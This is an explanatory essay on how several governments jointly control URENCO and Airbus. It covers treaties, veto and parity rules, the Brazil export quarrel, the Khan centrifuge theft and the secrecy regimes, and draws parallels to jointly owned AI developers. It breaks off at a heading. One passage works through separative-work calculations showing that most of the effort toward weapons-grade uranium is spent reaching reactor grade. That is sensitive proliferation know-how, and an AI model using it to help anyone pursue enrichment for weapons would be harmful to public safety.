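# Joint ownership of sensitive technology firms by several governments: URENCO, Airbus and proposals for AI

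## Two jointly owned firms and the legal tools that bind them

URENCO and Airbus are European companies over which several governments share control. Both ventures began in 1970. URENCO enriches uranium for use as fuel in power stations, and uranium enriched further can be used in bombs. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German electricity companies own the remaining third. Airbus makes airliners, helicopters, military aircraft and satellites. Most of its shares trade on the stock exchange, but France, Germany and Spain together hold about a quarter. Some people now propose that several governments should jointly own a frontier AI developer (an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability). Its founders would have to settle who makes decisions and what happens when an owner wants to leave, as the founders of URENCO and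 Airbus did.

### Why governments share a firm

Joint ownership is an awkward way to run a business. Each partner government wants jobs at home and a say in large decisions, and secrets that one state could guard alone must be shared across borders. Governments accept this mostly because of money. An aircraft programme or an enrichment plant needs years of investment before it earns anything, and a middle-sized country's home market is too small to repay it.

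Governments also often share ownership to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Around 1970 the United States enriched nearly all the uranium that Western power reactors used, and American manufacturers built most of the world's airliners. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands responded to the dependence on American enrichment with the Treaty of Almelo, the 1970 agreement under which they develop and exploit the gas centrifuge together. The preamble, as published in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), stresses the importance of building a substantial enrichment capacity in Europe. The first article commits the partners to a competitive position against other sources of enriched uranium.

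Governments may also go into business together to monitor each other. In the same treaty, the three states promise, jointly and separately, that nothing from their collaboration will help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. The definition of such a state expressly covers the signatories, and two of them met it because neither West Germany nor the Netherlands had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Each partner also gave up the right to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the joint venture. A purely West German enrichment industry would have alarmed the country's neighbours 25 years after the war, but two of those neighbours were partners in the joint venture from the start.

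### URENCO and the enrichment of uranium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the lighter isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want around 90 percent.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a rotor. This drives the heavier molecules towards the rotor wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so a plant links many in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas on to the next. Urenco explains in its account of the process that the enriched uranium is used to make fuel rods. The company stores the depleted remainder, known as tails.

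The same machines can make bomb material, because an operator can reach a higher concentration by sending the gas through more stages, or through the same stages again. Most of the work is in reaching reactor grade, so a country with a stock of reactor fuel and a working cascade has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, calculated as P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, p, t and f are their fractions of uranium-235, and V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)). For a plant that leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its tails, producing one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 units. If the plant first makes 4 percent reactor fuel, then enriches that fuel to 90 percent and reuses the leftovers of natural concentration as feed, about 143 of those units, or three quarters, go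 into reaching 4 percent.

At the end of 2012, URENCO had an enrichment capacity of 16.9 million separative work units a year and nearly 30 percent of the world market, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). It has a plant in each of its home countries, at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, and a fourth in New Mexico.

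Each country's third of Urenco belongs to a holding company. According to Urenco's *Governance* page, the British government holds its shares through Enrichment Investments Limited and the Dutch government through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, while the utilities E.ON and RWE split the German third equally through Uranit UK. On 13 November 2026, German newspapers reported that the federal government wants to buy the utilities' third. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) described the reasons as geostrategic. The day before, a new item of four billion euros for stakes in energy companies had appeared in the draft federal budget, according to a dpa-AFX report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE. The economics ministry declined to comment.

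The firm's main dates:

- 1970: Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands sign the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March.
- 1971: The treaty enters into force on 19 July, and URENCO becomes an English limited company on 31 August.
- 1992: The three governments sign the Treaty of Washington with the United States, which extends the Almelo conditions to a plant on American soil. The New Mexico plant starts up in 2010.
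- 2005: France joins the three in the Treaty of Cardiff, so that URENCO and its French competitor Areva (now Orano) can jointly own the company that designs and builds the centrifuges.
- 2013: All three national sides prepare to sell their shares. The ownership in thirds survives.

### Airbus, from consortium to listed company

Airbus started as a much looser arrangement. Airbus Industrie, founded in 1970, was a consortium in which French and German aircraft makers, joined later by a Spanish and then a British one, designed and sold airliners under one name but kept their own factories and accounts. Governments negotiated the workshare, meaning the division of jobs, factories and contracts among the participating countries. According to Université populaire de Toulouse's *Airbus un empire politiquement intouchable*, Aérospatiale of France was responsible for the cockpit and centre section,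 the German firm DASA for the fuselage, British Aerospace for the wings and CASA of Spain for the tail.

In July 2000 three of these national champions merged. Aerospatiale Matra, DASA and CASA became the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company, or EADS, with a listing in Paris, Frankfurt and four Spanish cities. British Aerospace, by then BAE Systems, stayed outside the merger and kept a fifth of the airliner business until 2006, which is why Britain still makes wings for Airbus but has no state shareholding in it. The later milestones are quickly told:

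- 2001: The airliner consortium becomes a single integrated company under EADS.
- 2012–2013: The core shareholders agree to end the pact through which they have controlled EADS, and a new settlement takes its place.
- 2014: EADS takes the name Airbus Group, which it shortens to Airbus in 2017.

Airbus (2026) reported revenue of 73.4 billion euros and 793 commercial aircraft deliveries for 2025. Its three state shareholders act through holding companies, which Airbus' *General information* page names as SOGEPA for France, GZBV for Germany and SEPI for Spain. In June 2026 France held 10.83 percent of Airbus, Germany 10.82 percent and Spain 4.08 percent, according to Zonebourse's *Actionnariat Airbus SE Deutsche Boerse AG*. The gap between France and Germany was about 126,000 shares out of 792 million. TCI, a London investment fund, held a larger stake than Spain.

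### Three layers of control

Governments that jointly own a firm can set out their agreement in a treaty, a contract between shareholders or the company's articles. Each binds different parties, and the choice determines who can go to court, or its equivalent, when someone breaks the agreement.

The Treaty of Almelo binds states, and only states can enforce it. A dispute goes first to the Joint Committee, the body of British, Dutch and German government representatives that supervises URENCO by unanimous vote. If the committee cannot find a friendly settlement, the governments try to reach one among themselves. After that, any government in the dispute can demand arbitration before a panel of three, which decides by majority and without appeal. If one side refuses to name its arbitrator, the other may ask the President of the European Court of Human Rights to do it. However, any other government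 can stop the arbitration by objecting on security grounds. This is a serious weakness, because the worst disputes in a centrifuge business are likely to involve security. Shareholders have no standing in the procedure. The company must carry out the committee's directives, but if it did not, the governments would have to compel it through their own laws and licences.

A shareholder agreement, or pact, is a private contract in which some of a company's owners agree how they will vote, appoint directors or sell shares. Signatories can sue each other for breaking it, or go to arbitration if the contract provides for that. Shareholders who did not sign have no rights or duties under it. A vote that breaks the pact usually still counts at the shareholders' meeting, so the injured partner has to seek damages or an injunction.

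Within those limits a pact can be powerful, as the old EADS pact was. The core French, German and Spanish shareholders pooled their votes under the Participation Agreement from 2000 to 2013. AFM's *Sociedad Estatal de Participaciones Industriales*, an entry in the Dutch financial regulator's public register, shows the Spanish state holding company with 5.40 percent of the capital and 45.09 percent of the votes. The French side's entry of December 2012, AFM's *Société de Gestion, de l'Aéronautique, de la Défence et de l'Espace*, lists 183 million shares and 373 million votes, with a "voting rights agreement" as the reason for the difference. The regulator attributed the whole pool to each member because the members counted as one voter for purposes of control. Spain therefore did not command 45 percent of the votes by itself.

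A company's articles of association are its constitution, and they bind the company and every shareholder, including those who buy in years later. The courts of the country where the company is registered enforce them, which means English courts for URENCO and Dutch courts for Airbus. Rules against outsiders naturally belong in the articles, because a pact could not bind a hostile buyer who had not signed it. Airbus's articles cap the holding of any shareholder, or group acting together, at 15 percent, with an exemption that leaves room for the three states' older stakes. Under the text published by Airbus (2021), anything above the cap counts as "excess shares", for which there is a special Dutch foundation.

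One layer can also constrain the others. URENCO has all three, and its treaty bars the owners from changing the company's founding documents or who owns it unless the Joint Committee allows the proposal to go ahead. EADS had a pact and articles but no treaty of this kind above them.

### Parity, veto, supermajority and golden share

Four devices recur in all three layers. One is parity, a rule that gives two or more national sides equal shares, seats or votes, whatever else they contribute. For example, the Almelo text from Her Majesty's Stationery Office entitles each government, or a company it nominates, to an equal interest in the joint enterprises. Two utilities came to hold the German third through this option to nominate companies.

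A national veto is one government's power to stop a decision alone, whether that power comes from a treaty, a contract or company articles. In URENCO's Joint Committee, each of the three governments has one vote and every decision needs all three votes, so any government can block a decision.

A supermajority is a threshold above half of the votes. At Airbus, each share carries one vote, and shareholders can amend the articles only with two thirds of the valid votes cast, according to the company's *Annual General Meetings* page. One or more shareholders with over a third of those votes can therefore block an amendment, much like a veto, and they need fewer shares to do so when turnout is low.

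A golden share is a special share, often a single one with a trivial face value, that gives a government fixed powers far greater than its investment would normally carry. The British government holds one in BAE Systems, which cannot lift its 15 percent limit on any foreign holder without the government's consent. By contrast, Airbus announced at the time of the 2012 settlement at EADS that no shareholder would have a veto at the shareholders' meeting.

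### Supervision by treaty and control through shares

URENCO's governments supervise the firm by treaty, regardless of who owns its shares, while the governments behind EADS acted through shareholdings and a pact. This difference explains most of the two companies' later history, and Germany's experience with both illustrates its drawbacks.

The German state owns no part of URENCO, but it has the same vote in the Joint Committee as Britain, which owns a third of the company. It would keep that vote if E.ON and RWE sold their shares. Hibbs and Rengifo judged in 2013 that a sale was unlikely to spread centrifuge technology because the governments, not the shareholders, are responsible for keeping the know-how secure. They added that the governments should recommit themselves to their treaty duties if the shares changed hands.

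The carmaker Daimler was the main shareholder on the German side of EADS. When Daimler wanted to sell, no treaty guaranteed Germany a seat, so it had to buy shares to keep its place. Under the plan Airbus set out in 2012, the state development bank KfW would take about 2.76 percent from Daimler and buy out the private investors in a consortium that owned another 7.44 percent. This would give German public bodies about 10.2 percent, rising to 12 percent if EADS bought back and cancelled as many of its own shares as planned.

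The treaty's Joint Committee decides on exports, secrecy, safeguards and changes of ownership, but it has no part in URENCO's day-to-day business. A government that wants to appoint directors or push for a particular investment needs shares. This may be why the German government is now ready to spend billions on a company whose most sensitive decisions it can already veto. Since July 1981 each of the three governments has also been free to withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice, though its commitments on secrecy and non-proliferation stay in force until the partners arrange a replacement for them.

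## The three-government committee that supervises URENCO

The Treaty of Almelo has seventeen articles and two annexes, one on patents and one on secrecy. It lets the company run the business but sets rules on who may own the company, which decisions need the governments' consent, what each government gives up and how a partner can leave.

Article I, as published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, gives the national sides equal shares "on a basis of equality of interest" but does not require them to pay equal amounts. The payments were fairly close anyway. The Dutch state invested 1.2 billion guilders in URENCO between 1970 and 1983. In a 2020 history of the company, Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power, says this roughly matched the German government's contribution up to 1992.

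The phrase "equality of interest" has applied to two very different arrangements at URENCO. For its first two decades, URENCO was mainly a sales office. The plants were more or less national, and a sister company called Centec coordinated research. In August 1993, URENCO became the owner of the plants, and each national side now owned a third of all of them.

The owners behind a country's one-third stake in URENCO can also change. Dutch industrial companies, including Philips and Shell, started with 45 percent of the Dutch holding company. They lost confidence in the business in 1976 and stopped investing, so the state paid for new capacity alone and their share shrank to 1.1 percent. The state bought their remaining shares in 2009 for 17 million euros. The Dutch stake in URENCO stayed at one third throughout.

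### What the committee decides

Each government sends the Joint Committee one accredited representative, who may bring advisers. The chair passes to a different country every year and carries no extra vote. The governments split the administrative costs equally.

Article II lists ten tasks for the committee. On some matters it decides, and on others it only gives advice. Because every decision needs three votes, one refusal generally leaves things as they are:

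| Subject | The committee's power | Effect of one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (checks that nobody diverts uranium to weapons) | Decides any question about them | Existing procedures continue |
| Secrecy | Decides questions about classification and security procedures | Existing procedures continue |
| Transfers outside the three countries | Decides on proposals to pass on information, license the technology or export equipment and materials | No transfer |
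| The joint firms' founding documents and membership | Approves them at the start, then decides whether a change may go ahead | No change |
| Sites of major installations | Approves the firms' proposals | No new site |
| Research under joint government grants | Approves the programmes | No joint grant |
| Agreements with other countries | Advises the governments on conditions | No agreed advice; the governments must still act jointly |
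| Technical or economic upheavals in the centrifuge business | Decides on measures or recommends them | No joint response |
| The meaning of the treaty, when the firms ask | Settles the question | The question stays open |

The committee's tenth task is to arrange royalties on patents. In the early years, it also had to approve any clause with major financial implications in the firms' main contracts. This requirement lasted until the partners had built their first 350 tonnes of annual separative capacity (350,000 separative work units), about 2 percent of what URENCO had by the end of 2012.

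The committee can issue binding directives to the joint firms at any time, but each directive requires a committee decision and so also needs all three votes. This makes the committee much better at preventing new exports, sites and owners than at stopping something it has already allowed. A government that votes yes and then changes its mind cannot use the committee to reverse the decision unless both partners agree. Without their agreement, it would have to rely on its own export licences and planning permits.

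The range of exports the committee must examine is also open to dispute. In 2019 URENCO sent 6,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from Gronau to Russia, officially for re-enrichment. According to Bannink, the Dutch government held that the committee was not responsible for such shipments. Bannink objects that the treaty makes the committee responsible for exports of any materials "produced or processed" under the collaboration, which must include the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Bannink's reading fits the treaty's wording better. But if all three governments are content to allow a shipment, an outsider has no way to bring it before the committee.

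Outsiders cannot read the committee's papers either. The Laka Foundation went to court to obtain them, but the Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy rules take precedence over national law. Bannink concludes that the Dutch records will stay closed for good. National parliaments can question their ministers about URENCO, but they cannot see how their own representative argued or voted.

### What the partners may not do alone

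The ban on exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership stands in Article III, and it also rules out helping anyone else to do so. New research for commercial use has to go to the joint firm first. Suppose the British government wants to fund a better rotor:

1. Britain offers the research programme to the joint firm.
2. If the firm has not accepted within four months, Britain can run the programme itself.
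3. Once there are results, Britain must offer those to the firm as well, on fair and reasonable terms.
4. If the firm has not accepted the results within another four months, Britain can use them.

The second offer matters because a research proposal that looks poor may still lead to something valuable. The deadlines stop the firm from blocking an idea by never replying. Under Article III, delay therefore frees the government that wants to act, whereas in the committee it helps whoever wants to prevent something.

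Each country gives up a separate national industry and in exchange gets a claim on the joint one. The firms must use their best endeavours to fill orders from customers in the three countries, even if this requires new plants. If the firms and the other partners will not put up all the extra money, but the customer's government or companies in its country cover the gap, the firms must meet the order.

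The ban covers only the commercial use of one technology, so a partner can develop and sell a different method of enrichment, as West Germany did in the 1970s. The governments must make sure that the joint firms produce no weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but in Bannink's reading Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, could enrich URENCO's product further for that purpose. The British government said it would do this only with uranium from Capenhurst.

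### Disputes, amendments and leaving

Under Article VIII, disputes about what the treaty or a committee decision means, or how to apply it, can go from the committee to a panel of arbitrators. This does little to resolve deadlock, because a government that votes against an export is normally exercising a right, and the arbitrators could not vote in its place. If two governments bring a case against the third, they must jointly appoint one arbitrator, so they have no numerical advantage on the panel.

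The treaty sets no criteria for a valid security objection to arbitration and gives no body the power to review one. A government accused of letting centrifuge secrets leak could therefore refuse arbitration by claiming that the hearing would expose secrets.

The committee has to approve an amendment unanimously, and then each government has to accept it in writing, so no government can lose its veto without its consent. The new text takes effect 30 days after the Dutch government has received notice of all the acceptances.

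The treaty has no expiry date, although some Dutch accounts describe it as a ten-year agreement that the partners could renew. Partners have had the right to withdraw since July 1981. Once one gives notice, the governments must promptly negotiate the consequences. If all three end the treaty together, they must conclude a protocol on disposing of assets and liabilities. The article on withdrawal has no such requirement, so a government that leaves alone cannot know in advance what will happen to its part in the business.

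Under Article XVII, a government that withdraws remains bound by the treaty's duties on secrecy, non-proliferation and safeguards, but not by the exclusivity rule in Article III. It could apparently set up its own commercial centrifuge industry, as long as it guarded the technology and kept it from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire a bomb. That gives some force to a threat to leave. Bannink adds that, in the prevailing opinion, one partner's departure would end the treaty altogether, and that governments came to use the threat to force decisions.

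### The board and the shareholder agreements

URENCO's board has overall control of the company and answers to the shareholders for its main policies and strategy. The board has committees for audit, sustainability, investment, and pay and appointments. According to URENCO, its executives meet the Joint Committee periodically.

Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act requires a director to act in the way most likely to promote the success of the company for its members as a whole. A government representative on the Joint Committee has no such duty to URENCO and can vote against a profitable export because it would be dangerous, or unpopular at home. A government that wants URENCO to forgo a sale for political reasons can therefore justify its position much more easily in the committee than in the boardroom.

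Urenco's shareholders also have contracts with each other. Some of the arrangement is public, including the division into thirds, the names of the holding companies, and the existence of shareholder agreements and constitutional documents that define the roles of the shareholders and the board. The company's articles are also public, because English companies must file them at Companies House. Urenco mentions the shareholder agreements on its governance page and in the account of its shareholding structure in its *Annual Report 2022*, but gives none of their terms in either place. It does not state there how many directors each third appoints, which decisions need every owner's consent, or what an owner must do before selling.

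More is known about a related contract because competition officials examined it. When the French company Areva arranged to buy half of ETC, URENCO's centrifuge-making subsidiary, the European Commission (2004) found that the two owners would appoint equal numbers of directors, and that each side's directors could veto strategic decisions such as the business plan and the budget. URENCO's own three-way agreement may differ, but the ETC terms show what shareholders in this industry want to be able to veto. Those decisions overlap little with the exports, secrets and safeguards on the Joint Committee's list.

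Some decisions have to go through both the treaty governments and the shareholders. When the Dutch state wanted to sell its shares, it held talks with its treaty partners, Britain and Germany, and with the other shareholders, according to the Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013). Britain belonged to both groups. The German government was only a treaty partner, and the utilities RWE and E.ON were only shareholders.

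### Brazil asks for centrifuges

The hardest early test of the unanimity rule began on 27 June 1975, when West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power stations in Brazil over 15 years. URENCO did not sign the contract, which was worth about 12 billion marks. West Germany also promised plants to enrich uranium and to reprocess used fuel. Reprocessing separates out the plutonium that forms in a reactor, which can be used in bombs.

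Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A year earlier, in 1974, India had tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

Gas centrifuges were Brazil's first choice for enrichment, but it did not get them. Drawing on German and Brazilian archives, *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) finds that Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the export. Britain also made a formal diplomatic protest. The evidence for the veto is fairly thin, because Bandarra cites a Brazilian admiral's testimony to a congressional inquiry that reported in 1990, and the committee's minutes are closed. West Germany's chief negotiator, Peter Hermes, also thought selling centrifuges was dangerous, so Bonn may not have pressed very hard for the export.

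The West German government offered the jet nozzle process instead, in which a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and a light gas flows round a tight curve and the heavier molecules drift to the outside. The process used huge amounts of electricity, and nobody had yet run it profitably. But a research centre in Karlsruhe had developed it, and URENCO's partners had no vote on it because the treaty covers only the gas centrifuge.

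German officials argued that the jet nozzle was too inefficient to be much use for weapons. Bandarra notes that South Africa, which licensed the process in 1974, later used it to make nuclear explosives. The British and Dutch veto protected the centrifuge, but it could not stop Germany from helping Brazil to enrich uranium by other means.

### The quarrel over Brazil's fuel

URENCO was to supply fuel for Brazil's reactors until Brazil's own enrichment plant could work. The committee had to approve this export of material, and each government wanted something different.

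West Germany wanted quick approval, because its reactor industry could hardly sell power stations abroad if Britain or the Netherlands might withhold the fuel. Britain had objected to transferring technology but was content to sell fuel once Brazil accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Netherlands wanted Brazil to join the NPT first. Dutch officials argued that even under full inspection Brazil could use a reprocessing plant to make a "crude explosive device".

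According to Bandarra, the Dutch also had a commercial worry. The United States disliked the German deal, and the Dutch government feared that the Americans might retaliate in a way that hurt the plant at Almelo. The Dutch proposed delaying the export permit until the plant was finished. But the Brazilian contract was URENCO's first large export order and the main reason to expand Almelo.

Accounts differ on how the Dutch used their veto. In Bannink's account, the Netherlands agreed in the Joint Committee in March 1976 to supply Brazil, and the dispute began afterwards, when the smallest party in Labour prime minister Joop den Uyl's coalition threatened a cabinet crisis over the safeguards. Britain and West Germany refused to reopen terms they regarded as settled, and Brazil rejected stricter conditions as discriminatory. Bandarra describes a Dutch refusal to authorise the exports and mentions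 no earlier consent. The two accounts could both be true if the Dutch accepted the contract in principle and then withheld the permissions it needed. In that case, they had already given up their strongest leverage by agreeing in March 1976.

The Netherlands' partners, Britain and West Germany, both let it be known that they might abandon the treaty in 1981, Bannink writes. West Germany warned that without a prompt decision to expand Almelo it would have to build a plant on its own soil. Some Dutch politicians also wanted to leave, but because they opposed the expansion. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear politics, the congress of the Radicals, the small party in Den Uyl's coalition, voted for the Netherlands to quit URENCO at the first opportunity. The next day Labour's congress rejected the expansion of Almelo by 6,511 votes to 5,114, against the wishes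 of Labour's own ministers.

Den Uyl's government fell in 1977, and at the end of that year a new cabinet of Christian Democrats and Liberals accepted the expansion and the supply. By then the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was warning that Brazil might turn to the United States or France once its commitment ran out on 31 March 1978.

In January 1978 Brazil made a concession, agreeing that any plutonium from URENCO's fuel would be stored under an IAEA scheme or one that Brazil and the three governments would work out themselves, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Brazil uranium supplies*). In March an MP asked Tony Benn, the energy secretary, whether he would use the British veto. "There is no need for a veto," Benn replied, on the grounds that the conditions were adequate (Hansard, 1978).

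The Dutch parliament took longer. In March 1978 between 45,000 and 50,000 people marched in Almelo against the expansion, many of them because of Brazil. On 11 May another British minister said that "prolonged discussions" with the Dutch, the Germans and Brazil were still going on (Hansard, 1978). Five days later the company started groundwork for the expansion at Almelo without waiting for a final decision.

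At the end of June the Dutch parliament approved the supply, with support from parties holding 81 of the 150 seats. A group of Christian Democrats had criticised the deal for months but voted for it under the threat of another cabinet crisis.

### What the Dutch obtained

In notes exchanged with the Netherlands on 1 September 1978, Brazil accepted IAEA inspection and a ban on explosive use for the uranium and any nuclear material later derived from it (Tractatenblad, *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*, 1978). It promised not to re-export any of this material without West Germany's consent. It also accepted the storage of plutonium from URENCO fuel reprocessed in Brazil.

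The Dutch ambassador added that one of the storage schemes would be ready before any reprocessing took place. This was only a shared "understanding", and the ambassador did not say what would happen if the four governments failed to agree on a scheme.

The Netherlands, which had given up its resistance to the sale, obtained firmer commitments from West Germany three days later, in letters that the Tractatenblad (1978) also printed. West Germany would need Dutch agreement before it allowed Brazil to re-export any uranium that had come from the Netherlands, or material made from it. It also had to tell the Dutch government how Brazil would guard the material and seek its agreement to any change.

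The Dutch objections changed the terms of the fuel contract but did not stop it. Agreement took two and a half years from the committee's decision in March 1976, going by Bannink's date. The main Dutch demand failed, since Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998. The delay did not obviously deprive Brazil of any fuel. Benn told MPs in June 1978 that deliveries were not due until after an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle had ended (Hansard, 1978). As of February 1980, URENCO had supplied only utilities in its three home countries, according to a junior minister (Hansard, 1980).

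Later events removed much of the value of the concessions the Dutch had won. In April 1981 it emerged that Capenhurst in Britain, rather than Almelo in the Netherlands, would enrich Brazil's uranium. The Dutch veto over re-exports applied only to material from the Netherlands, so as the letters were worded, it did not cover uranium from Capenhurst. Brazil's nuclear programme fell behind schedule and ran short of money, and its order shrank. West Germany eventually delivered one power station but no reprocessing plant, so the storage scheme had none of the plutonium that had worried the Dutch.

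West Germany also got the enrichment plant it had threatened to build. In December 1978 the Dutch government agreed to a URENCO plant at Gronau, just over the German border. The plant opened in 1985.

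## Keeping centrifuge technology secret across borders

A government's power to veto exports doesn't stop an employee from secretly taking designs abroad, so the Treaty of Almelo also has rules on who may see centrifuge technology and what they may do with it. The UK government published the treaty as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The relevant rules are in Article V on secrecy, Article VI on nuclear weapons, Article VII on inspection, and a security annex.

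### Promises and inspections

Article VI opens with the ban on helping any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire a bomb. The ban covers information and equipment as well as uranium, and the governments undertake to "ensure" that nobody breaks it. A government therefore seems to fail in this duty if a private laboratory on its territory lets a design reach a foreign weapons programme, even if no official knew about it.

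The article's other promise applies only to the joint firms, which must not produce "weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons" or other nuclear explosives. This wording does not limit how highly the firms may enrich uranium for other purposes. That became important in 2026, when Britain asked URENCO for help with reactor fuel for its armed forces.

Article VII provides for checks on both promises. In 1970 inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covered West Germany and the Netherlands, while Britain, which had not yet joined Euratom, kept its own accounts of nuclear material. The governments agreed to consult and visit each other to make sure both systems worked. The IAEA also carried out inspections wherever a partner had accepted them.

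Exports to customers outside the European Union must meet further conditions, which the Dutch government explained to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in the 2019–2020 parliamentary year. The exporter needs a licence, and the customer's government must give formal assurances about civil use, physical protection and re-export. The material must also stay under IAEA supervision for as long as it is in the customer's country.

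Inspectors can check whether uranium is missing, but this won't reveal whether someone has copied a centrifuge drawing, because copying doesn't change the amount of uranium. The security annex is meant to protect the drawings.

### How the partners handle each other's secrets

The annex links three national secrecy systems instead of creating a common one. Each government names an agency to run the arrangements on its territory. If West Germany sends the Netherlands a paper marked *geheim*, the procedure is as follows:

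1. The paper travels by diplomatic bag or another secure route that the agencies have agreed.
2. The Dutch agency adds the matching Dutch grade, which it may not lower without German consent.
3. Dutch holders protect the paper as they would a Dutch secret of that grade, and at least to a minimum standard that the partners have agreed.
4. If the paper goes missing, or the Dutch reasonably suspect a leak, they must tell the German agency without delay.

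Similarly, before a visit, the visitor's own state vets the visitor and writes to the host country's agency, stating how long the permission lasts and the highest level of classified information it covers.

Each partner therefore relies on the others to vet their own people. The Joint Committee can demand reports from the national agencies, but the annex gives it no inspectors and gives no partner the right to search another's laboratories. After a leak, only the country where it happened can investigate and prosecute. The other governments may hand over evidence and must be told the outcome.

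### A. Q. Khan in Amsterdam

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who stole the centrifuge designs, worked for a research contractor and never for URENCO itself. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that did research for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in URENCO. The Dutch security service had cleared him only for less sensitive material, but he saw much more. He visited the plant at Almelo, and in autumn 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating secret German design papers into Dutch. He also learned which companies supplied the parts.

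India had tested its nuclear device that May, and Khan had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Frits Veerman, who shared an office with Khan, saw classified drawings at Khan's home. Veerman said that he told his superiors and that they did nothing. In 1975 Khan asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, and FDO moved him to less sensitive work, but nobody arrested him.

Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. His claim came thirty years later and is hard to check. If it is true, the authorities knew enough to stop Khan and chose not to. Veerman described a failure at a lower level, in a firm that did not want to hear about a leak, and the two accounts could both be true.

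Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, supposedly on holiday, and did not return to his job. He was soon running Pakistan's enrichment programme and buying parts from some of the European suppliers he knew. Pakistan was already working from designs taken out of the Netherlands while Dutch politicians were arguing about plutonium that Brazil might one day separate.

A German television programme made the theft public in 1979. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for writing letters that asked former contacts for more secrets. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Some of the stolen designs were German, but under the annex West Germany could not bring its own case over a leak in Amsterdam.

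Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The stolen technology also went into secret programmes in Libya and Iran, as Hibbs and Rengifo note. A thief can copy a design without taking it from its owner, as with the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it up), so recovering the papers would not have undone the theft.

The safety of West Germany's secrets had depended on security at a subcontractor's office in another country, which West Germany had no right to check. The risk also grows with the number of partners. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others. Over 30 years, the risk of at least one serious leak would be about 26 percent for a country that kept its secrets to itself and about 60 percent for three countries that shared everything.

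Germany, like the Netherlands, failed to keep centrifuge technology secret. Hibbs and Rengifo write that Iraqi agents also stole it. Former employees of the German contractor MAN sold them designs in the late 1980s. The Dutch and German thefts both went through contractors, which the three governments supervised least.

### Bringing in the Americans and the French

URENCO's governments later extended the arrangement to two more countries, although each addition created new places where secrets could leak. The first was the United States, where URENCO wanted to build a plant. The 1992 Treaty of Washington allowed classified information about the plant to pass between Europe and the United States.

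France joined through the Treaty of Cardiff. Its nuclear company Areva wanted to replace an old enrichment plant that used gaseous diffusion rather than centrifuges. URENCO agreed to share its better technology through the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). It moved its centrifuge know-how to ETC before Areva became half-owner, and both companies received licences to use the technology in their own plants.

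The Cardiff treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), creates a Quadripartite Committee of the four governments. The committee supervises ETC and, like the Joint Committee, decides unanimously. France promised that any plant on its soil using ETC's technology would not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons and would remain under IAEA safeguards. Britain also has nuclear weapons, but its safeguards duty is looser because the Almelo treaty requires only "appropriate" procedures that match each partner's international obligations.

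The secrecy rules had become tighter by then:

| Subject | Almelo annex, 1970 | Cardiff treaty, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to papers graded confidential or higher | People cleared under national rules that meet an agreed minimum | Cleared people who need to know; citizens of other countries only if all four governments agree |
| Copies of secret papers | No specific rule | The country of origin can forbid copying; holders must register the papers and check them every year |
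| Shareholders | No specific rule | No access to classified information by virtue of owning shares |
| News of a leak | Goes to the country of origin or the Joint Committee | Goes to the committee and the other national agencies, followed by the findings and the corrective action |
| Prosecution | Only by the country where the leak happened | The same |

The citizenship rule would have kept Khan away from the German papers unless every government had agreed to admit him. It would not have stopped the Germans who sold designs to Iraq. A need-to-know rule might have done more in both cases, but only if contractors had enforced it.

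Leaving is harder under the Cardiff treaty. It entered into force on 1 July 2006 for 30 years and then renews for ten years at a time, so a government cannot withdraw alone before 2036. As under the Almelo treaty, a government that withdraws is still bound by the secrecy duties.

Britain and Germany ratified the Cardiff treaty quickly. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the Dutch parliament debated it for two years because members feared the new company would help the technology spread. Some of that debate must have come before the signing in July 2005, since the treaty took effect less than a year later.

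The last extension was the *Treaty of Paris* (2011), between the United States and the four Cardiff governments. It covered an American plant that Areva planned to own and equip with ETC's centrifuges but never built. The Washington treaty continued to govern URENCO's plant in New Mexico.

### Machines without the design

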